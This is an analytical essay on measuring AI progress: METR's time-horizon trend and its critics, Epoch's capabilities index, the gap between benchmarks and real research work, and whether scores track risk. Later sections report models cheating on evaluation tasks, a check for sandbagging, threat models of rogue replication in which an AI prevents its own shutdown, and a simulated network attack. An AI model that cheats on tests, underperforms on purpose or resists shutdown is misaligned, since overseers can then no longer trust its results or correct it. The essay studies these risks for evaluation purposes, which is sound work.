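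In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without that assumption, using code written almost entirely by AI. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

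Leaving out failed human attempts also biases the result. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than a minute succeeded. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task is long for at least some people, but those ten hours don't enter the average. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations, as one would expect from errors that affect all tasks alike. If every human time is too short by half, every model's horizon is too, and the line on the chart moves down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data can't rule out, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, their times understate the length of those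 tasks, and the real trend is steeper than the chart's.

The fitting method has caused errors too. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This change is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but as large as some gaps between successive models. METR originally fitted a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed METR's finding that a single slope for all models generally predicts held-out results better, presumably because few models have enough results to estimate their slopes reliably.

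Changing the tasks has so far shifted time horizons less than one might expect. When METR (2026) introduced the January suite, it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new values generally lay within the old intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320. But the intervals are so wide that quite large changes would also have fallen within them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the rule for counting cheating moved the horizon from 11.3 hours to over 270, a far larger effect than any of these errors.

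### The suite of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did much worse.

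The headline figures have reached the public mostly second-hand. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no uncertainty interval for either number, and "about a working week" could cover a wide range.

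The two figures fit earlier results. Lee gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 3 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months later with a horizon of 40 hours. That increase is 3.7 doublings, or one every three and a half months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different suites.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The four-month doubling that the press accounts give as the original trend comes from later estimates. METR's January figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, or just under three months, which is faster than 3.6 months, so the new figure doesn't show a further acceleration. It may not show a slowdown either, because the recent horizon estimates can change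 a lot.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. The original paper extended its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. A working month is about two doublings beyond a working week, so at 3.6 months per doubling the same calculation now gives the spring of 2027. The faster pace also means that errors in the measured horizons shift the date less. If all the horizons were ten times too long, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, which is almost two years at the old pace and one year at the new one.

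A more important question for the longer tasks is how METR knows their length. Newsroom America describes the human times for these tasks as estimates, and timing several professionals on week-long tasks would be very expensive. Estimates for long projects are notoriously unreliable, and their errors may well grow with length. Suppose each doubling of the estimated time corresponds to only 0.8 doublings of the time people would actually need. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then be 4.5 months if measured with those actual times, and more AI runs would not reveal the error.

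A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had also warned about the curve's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. This is roughly true of METR's tasks up to 30 hours, but it may not hold for longer ones. A two-week task might consist of many easy steps and be little harder for an agent than a two-day task. Or it might require the agent to keep track of a plan that no longer fits in its working memory, which would make it much harder. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks, so that readers can see where the relationship flattens or steepens. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on diagnostics for the time horizon and another on a modelling method called MCI.

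### Tasks that differ from real work

Some critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart says almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and he begins with a list from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues name five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

- Software scores every task automatically, which limits open-endedness and the need for value judgments.
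- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

All five make the tasks easier than real work, or at least easier for a machine. The shop's repair job differs from METR's tasks in at least two ways, because customers keep paying while the agent works and one wrong edit can break the whole shop.

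METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes or a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result.

Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the trend, which was similar for the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau in either. This is compatible with Witkin's point about the level of performance, which would justify a large discount on any particular horizon. But the rate of improvement matters more to a forecaster. The 30% figure comes from models released by early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

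But all of these tasks, including the messier half, are scored automatically, so the comparison can't show what happens when work can't be checked by machine. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI benchmarks in general have this problem, because choosing tasks that software can mark as right or wrong selects for clear-cut work, even within computer science. Kwa and colleagues concede that their experiments would have detected only large differences in trend, and they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

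Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170, have public solutions. He could match 35 of the 46 task families in METR's study to HCAST's own ratings, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. Kwa and colleagues keep most of the task contents private, which protects the tasks METR wrote itself but not those whose solutions were already online. Memorised answers would raise newer models' horizons more, because their training data is more recent. This could make the trend too steep, which a constant error in human times would not do.

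### Whose working time counts

Witkin criticises METR most strongly for how it timed people. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional network of METR's employees, and each attempted about four tasks. This left around three successful timings per task for the tasks in METR's original study. Witkin calls it unscientific to draw conclusions about software engineers in general from so few people with the same connections.

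He also notes that the engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But the bonuses he describes encouraged faster work. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate for each hour the task took people on average, and the fastest person got a further full hourly rate for each of those hours. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer on $75 an hour would earn an extra $75 by taking an hour longer, but could lose a $300 bonus for being fastest. Engineers who didn't expect to be fastest still had an incentive to work slowly. The pay scheme could therefore bias the times in either direction, though probably not by much.

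A larger problem is that the time a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues from METR's internal projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Both groups were competent, but the maintainers already knew the code, the history of its bugs and what their colleagues would accept.

METR's horizons correspond to the contractors' times. If the same ratios held across the whole suite, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for an outsider would be 16 to 58 minutes for someone who knew the project. The 16-to-58-minute range is the better comparison for an employer who is thinking of giving an agent an experienced employee's work, while the outsider's time is better for judging what an agent could do for an attacker who has never seen the target's code.

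These objections weaken the horizon estimates more than the trend. A sample of unusually fast people would make every horizon too short, and a sample of people without context would make every horizon too long, but neither would change the doubling time if the bias were about the same for short and long tasks. That is doubtful, because knowing the project helps more on a two-day repair than on a question about file names. The trend in maintainers' time could therefore be slower than the trend in METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, which has estimates of a maintainer's time. They suggest that those estimates may understate how long contractors need for the easier tasks, which would again make the measured trend depend on whose time METR uses.

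### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accept that METR built its tasks with care, but they reject the measure because the time a person needs for a task depends on many things besides difficulty. The time needed to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so it's unclear what the human time for writing a song would mean.

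Marcus and Davis also think the 50% point is arbitrary. METR gives GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes, but Marcus and Davis suspect that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 passes half of each.

A time horizon depends on both the model and the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian define it only for a given model on a particular distribution of tasks. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that horizons can differ by a large factor between domains. METR's data don't support a statement such as "this model can do anything a person can do in five hours", and METR's paper doesn't make it.

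Human time can still be useful within METR's suite, where the method depends on models failing more often on tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 26 models and found that human time predicts difficulty well overall. It may not do so on other kinds of tasks. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found little connection between human time and success, and doubted that a horizon made sense for them. Other researchers found a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The objection therefore holds against a general "time horizon of AI" but mostly fails against a horizon for checkable software tasks.

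### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two rises are equally hard to achieve. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming a straight line. The relationship was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one.

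A small improvement could therefore move a model across the whole flat stretch. By Lee's figures, horizons grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, and most of that tenfold gain lies in the flat stretch, so it represents less progress than a tenfold gain from 30 minutes upwards. Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions on held-out tasks. It also moved the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's 95% intervals.

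Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores almost coincide with METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore represent rising ability on its tasks well, even where the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading.

Lewis's objection that a higher score doesn't show how much better a system is is more fundamental, because it also applies to ability scores. A model with twice the horizon needn't be twice as capable, and there is no independent reason to think that going from one hour to two adds as much capability as going from ten hours to twenty. If these steps aren't equal, a straight line on a logarithmic chart partly reflects the choice of scale, and the same history could look like acceleration or a slowdown on another scale.

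METR's method has one defence against this, because hours of human work mean something outside the test, however they relate to capability. An estimate such as "tasks of about a week" can therefore be checked against experience in a way that an ability score can't.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index gives up that outside meaning in exchange for much wider coverage. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as the main alternative to the time horizon. It uses the same family of statistical models but doesn't tie ability to human time, so it can combine many benchmarks, including ones for which nobody has timed a person. Its basic formula is

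score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the published scores.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Those scores put the old model 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. A new model that has taken only the hard benchmark scores 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above the old model. The formula predicts it would score about 95% on the easy benchmark. With enough such overlaps, Epoch AI can link models from 2023 to models from 2026, even though the early benchmarks have long been too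 easy for newer models.

The units in such a model are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra means that the newer model has better odds on a typical benchmark, though the gap is somewhat smaller than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scores aren't percentages, and their ratios aren't meaningful, so a score of 167 doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

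The index and the time horizon agree fairly well on these three models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon went from 4 minutes to 3 hours, or about 4.4 points per doubling of the horizon. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 4.5 points per doubling, taking a working week as 40 hours. Three models and a rounded horizon aren't enough to establish a general rule. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers software can check, and training aimed at such tasks would raise both.

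Using a single capability number also means assuming that models differ mainly in one respect. If one model is better at mathematics and another at long programming jobs, their positions on the index depend on which benchmarks it includes. Faulty tests and leaked answers also affect the index, although an error in one benchmark matters less when the index includes many.

METR has also tried a unit with equal steps. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the cheaper choice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labor, based on about 16 hours at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run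 and estimated their expenditure horizons at between $0 and $3,300.

A dollar is the same size throughout this scale, and the result doesn't depend on a pass mark. But the human cost figure comes from an AI model's estimates and interviews with two contributors, and METR calls it very uncertain. The horizon would also change with wages or the price of computing, even if the agents stayed the same.

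## Whether rising scores match progress in real work

Time horizons and capability indices are both rising fast, and both rely mostly on tasks that software can check. Such measures can overstate the level of real work an agent can do today, or the trend in how fast that level is growing. An employer deciding which jobs to hand over this month needs an accurate level, but a forecaster can use one that is far too high, provided it is too high by the same factor every year.

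### Constant, closing and widening gaps

Suppose an agent can do benchmark tasks that take a person an hour, but real jobs that take only six minutes, so the benchmark overstates its ability tenfold. Over the next year, its benchmark horizon doubles every four months and reaches eight hours. The table shows three ways its horizon on real jobs could change over that year.

| Gap | Doubling time for real work | Real jobs after a year | Benchmark too high by | Real jobs reach 8 hours after |
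|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 months | 48 minutes | 10 times | 25 months |
| Closing | 3 months | 96 minutes | 5 times | 19 months |
| Widening | 6 months | 24 minutes | 20 times | 38 months |

If the gap between the benchmark and real work stays constant, the benchmark shows the right trend, and real work follows about 13 months behind. If the gap widens, real work reaches the eight-hour mark 26 months after the benchmark does, and the delay keeps growing.

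A "constant" gap here means a constant ratio. The same gap measured in time grows from 54 minutes to more than seven hours, so two people can disagree about whether a gap is widening just because they use different scales.

In METR's study of project maintainers, the share of patches they accepted seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores, which was early but weak evidence of a widening gap. Newer data come from inside the AI companies.

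### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks the company's researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These levels are far below what the benchmarks suggest. On METR's tasks, the best public models have a 50% horizon of about a working week. Naam compares real work with benchmarks at an 80% success rate. He says agents reach that rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. The models' index scores imply horizons of roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

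Part of this gap arises because METR bases its horizons on the working times of outsiders, who are much slower than people who know the project. If the companies' researchers are ten times as fast as an outsider, a factor of 3 or 4 remains for other differences, such as vaguer instructions and stricter standards. The benchmark figure may also be off, because it is projected from index scores.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's headline percentages are compatible with either a growing or a constant gap. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks and fit METR's type of curve to the March and October figures, the result depends on whether we let the curve's slope change between the two months.

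| Curve | Doubling time of the 50% length | Doubling time of the 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 5 months | 19 months |
| Same slope for both months | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, real work fell behind a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and it fell far behind at 80%. But it kept up when the fit used a single slope, which generally predicts better on METR's data. Four percentages aren't enough to tell which result is right. The 80% figures also depend on extending the curve to tasks of less than half an hour, much shorter than the tasks behind the four percentages.

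The 80% length could also lag because some requests are impossible for any agent. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a large improvement would barely raise the 80% length. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, but it depends on guessing how many requests no agent could have completed.

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news summary of the update. The figures understate progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

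Benchmarks also have a selection problem. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Benchmarks therefore contain little work that models won't be able to do for a decade, however common that work is in real jobs. This would make scores rise faster than they would on a representative sample of someone's work, and it is a plausible reason for a widening gap between scores and progress in real work.

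### Developers' time and developers' output

METR has also tried to measure the practical benefit of AI directly, in a randomised trial where experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it sped them up. The trial used models from early 2025, so its main result is out of date. The developers' mistake is still relevant because much of the later evidence relies on people's estimates of their own productivity.

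METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes a follow-up trial. Its data suggest that newer models do speed developers up materially, but METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, and presumably didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

This selection hides some of the benefit. If AI halves the time for five of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If a developer keeps three of those five out of the study, the measured saving is 14%.

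Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who finishes four one-hour tasks in parallel in 90 minutes takes 50% longer on each task but gets well over twice as much done per hour.

Studies of output avoid this difficulty by counting what developers finish. In a 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that merged work doubled. Merged work is a better measure than code written because someone has accepted it. But counting merges doesn't measure how useful each merge is, and busy reviewers may have become less strict.

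Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. The extra code might make releases bigger, be waiting for review, or have little value. A company that judged its progress by coding activity could overestimate its gain in releases sixfold.

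This also casts doubt on an argument by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and first author on the original time-horizon paper. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applies standard economic models to this figure, and all of them imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same thing, the true increase would be fourfold. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

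### Anthropic's faster progress

The strongest evidence that scores track progress in real work comes from AI research. If giving AI researchers higher-scoring models speeds up their research, those models are more useful in practice. METR looked for this speedup in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

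The main public result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is now improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

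METR is confident that Anthropic's current acceleration isn't caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

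Outsiders can't check most of this. The Indian Express reports that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

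The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Adding the newest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

The evidence that AI is responsible comes partly from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR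 (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things.

An individual gain of 12 times could be real even if the company-wide gain is only about 2 times. For example, if AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and didn't affect the other half, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast. But self-reports are a poor basis for deciding how much of the acceleration to credit to AI, because developers in the 2025 trial felt faster when they were slower.

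A bigger problem is that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. If Anthropic trained its models more intensively on such tasks, the index would rise faster without an equal improvement in anything else. METR gives this as one reason its estimate may be too high. Another is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the old rate was 20% below normal, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. METR also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

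Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, because spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

According to the Russian summary, the work agents do for each OpenAI researcher has grown 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change in how fast benchmark scores are rising. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, but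 they don't suggest that the rate of improvement has doubled.

Even so, METR's finding deserves considerable weight, because the redacted evidence apparently convinced people who had started out doubtful. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment came to think a doubling was likely, though thezvi says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Their conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about broader, less clearly defined work.

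### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs but considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

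Both skills matter for automating AI research, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and whether an argument holds up, often long before any results show whether they were right.

The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". Even so, none of their designs were useful. Perhaps the bar is basic competence, and a competent design can still be too unoriginal or impractical for anyone to want to run it.

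Newsroom America doesn't give the number of designs, arguments or graders. If METR's researchers scored 10 designs and found none useful, as many as 26% of the designs models produce could still be useful. With 30 designs, the limit would be about 10%.

The article also doesn't report how METR's researchers would have rated designs by their own colleagues. Even good human designs might often fail, just as maintainers in METR's earlier study rejected many patches written by people. The philosophy task has a human comparison, but philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the result depends on whose scores count as correct.

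Two verbal ratings a year apart also show improvement but don't give a growth rate, so we can't tell from them whether judgment is improving as fast as the time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

### From checkable to uncheckable work

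Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This works well when a program can check the answer. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because the benefit may take years to appear and experts may disagree about it even then.

Sceptics such as Witkin and Naam therefore expect benchmark scores to predict performance on messier work poorly. Models are clearly better in some domains than others. In METR's January note, time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR attributes the result for visual computer tasks partly to poor perception, though, so it isn't evidence that models lack judgment.

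Gains on long, checkable tasks may carry over to other work because these tasks also require general skills, such as planning, understanding instructions and noticing mistakes. A model that gets better at these skills should improve even at work that nobody can reward directly. The higher ratings for evaluation design fit this view, but they would be weaker evidence if developers had trained their models specifically on that kind of work.

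METR's trial of the expenditure horizon offers some support to both sides. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed to speed up the training of a small language model, and that their apparent gains were noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original.

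In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but on only 29% of tasks to build training and evaluation environments and 25% of tasks to write code for running models. A program can test much of that code, while the quality of an answer to a technical question is often a matter of opinion. Unless the difference in success rates is due to the length of the tasks, agents' success depends on more than how easy their work is to check.

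People at OpenAI still seem to supply most of the important ideas. According to the Russian summary, staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from humans, although one specialist in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said an agent had suggested important ones. Another believed he was still better than the models at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

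Benchmark gains seem to carry over to real work partly and with a delay, rather than fully or not at all. Models are improving at work that can't be checked automatically, but they remain much worse at it than their time horizons would suggest. It is still unknown whether the delay is constant or growing. METR could find out by giving the same judgment tasks to each new generation of models and having graders score the results alongside human work, without knowing which is which.

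AI research could speed up a great deal even if agents' judgment didn't improve, because people can make the decisions while agents do the rest. Anthropic's staff told METR that this is mostly how they work now. If the decisions take up a fifth of the work and never get faster, agents can make the research at most five times as fast.

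## Whether capability scores track risk

Claims about AI risk usually start from a threat model, which describes who could cause a particular harm and how. Testers can't let anyone commit the harmful act, so they choose tasks that seem to require the same abilities and use the score as a stand-in. For example, they have an agent attack a practice network to find out whether criminals could use it to break into a company.

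A simple formula shows how much this leaves out. If people use a model to attempt some harmful act, the expected extra harm is roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H,

where N is the number of attempts, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without the model, and H is the harm from each success. A capability score is mainly evidence about p₁. N depends on who wants to cause harm and can get hold of the model, and p₀ on what they could manage with a search engine and some patience. Safeguards may also keep p₁ well below what the model's abilities would allow. If the worry is that an agent will cause harm on its own initiative, N depends on its propensities, which are the business of conduct tests.

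### What a low or a high score can support

A low score is stronger evidence that a model is "not yet able" to do something when elicitation is good. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and they use a test that a model without the ability always fails. If good elicitation means that a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 30% to about 2%. With a poor prompt and a small budget, a model with the ability might fail half the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to about 18%.

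Elicitation depends heavily on the computing budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that testers need to let recent models use many tokens to see what they can do. AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons for cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit makes models comparable over time, and that without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. A score measured under a token limit can therefore be good evidence about a trend but poor evidence about what a model can't do.

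A high score can overstate risk. An agent that earns one without cheating can do the test task, but harm also requires that the ability carries over to real conditions, that someone uses it, and that nobody stops them.

### The case for calling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low-risk

In November 2025, METR published an unusually explicit argument that based a claim about risk on a capability score. It had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for two threat models. In one, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes capabilities to grow very rapidly. In the other, called rogue replication, an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of humans and prevents anyone from shutting it down. METR considers both to be steps towards an AI takeover. It asked whether any model OpenAI developed over the next six months could bring about either one.

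METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, using high but plausible values for the horizon and its growth rate and starting the projection 60 days early in case OpenAI was already using a similar model internally. METR thinks most reasonable versions of the calculation stay below 20 hours, and it judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either threat model.

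That last step rests on judgment, because no experiment has shown what horizon a model would need. METR argues that in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, so people who still have to do this can't become ten times as fast. METR also relies on its experience that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

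The margin depends on how quickly the horizon doubles. Twenty hours is 7.4 times the measured horizon, or 2.9 doublings above it. At one doubling every four months, reaching it would take nearly a year. At the faster rate METR later estimated, one every 89 days, it would take about eight and a half months. Subtracting the 60-day head start leaves about six and a half months, barely longer than the period the forecast covers.

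METR also checked whether its own choices had made the horizon too short.

| Treatment of the data | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min |

METR describes the last figure as still far from concerning, which seems right for the model it tested. But the worst-case projection was about five times the measured horizon, and multiplying 5 hours 15 minutes by five gives about 26 hours, which is over the ceiling. METR had good reasons to prefer the standard figure, because the cheating was unambiguous and METR had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, but the margin for future models was still thinner than it appears in the table.

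METR's elicitation was fairly thorough. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it has allowed so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Two other harnesses seemed to do worse than its own. METR looked for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and found none. It calls this evidence weak, partly because the model could easily have recognised a METR task.

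Some of METR's assumptions relied on statements from OpenAI that METR didn't verify. OpenAI said that it hadn't suppressed the relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, as with the later report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such an argument may stop working for later models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That is close to METR's worst-case forecast for April, although the forecast covered only OpenAI's models. METR later estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The same choice changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of 1.4 and did not affect the conclusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol's two estimates fall on either side of the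 20-hour ceiling, so the argument is inconclusive for that model.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Cyber tests come closer to the harmful act, because an agent can attack a practice network in much the same way as a real one. AISI built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an agent attacks a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

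AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was the first to report a model finishing the whole attack. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

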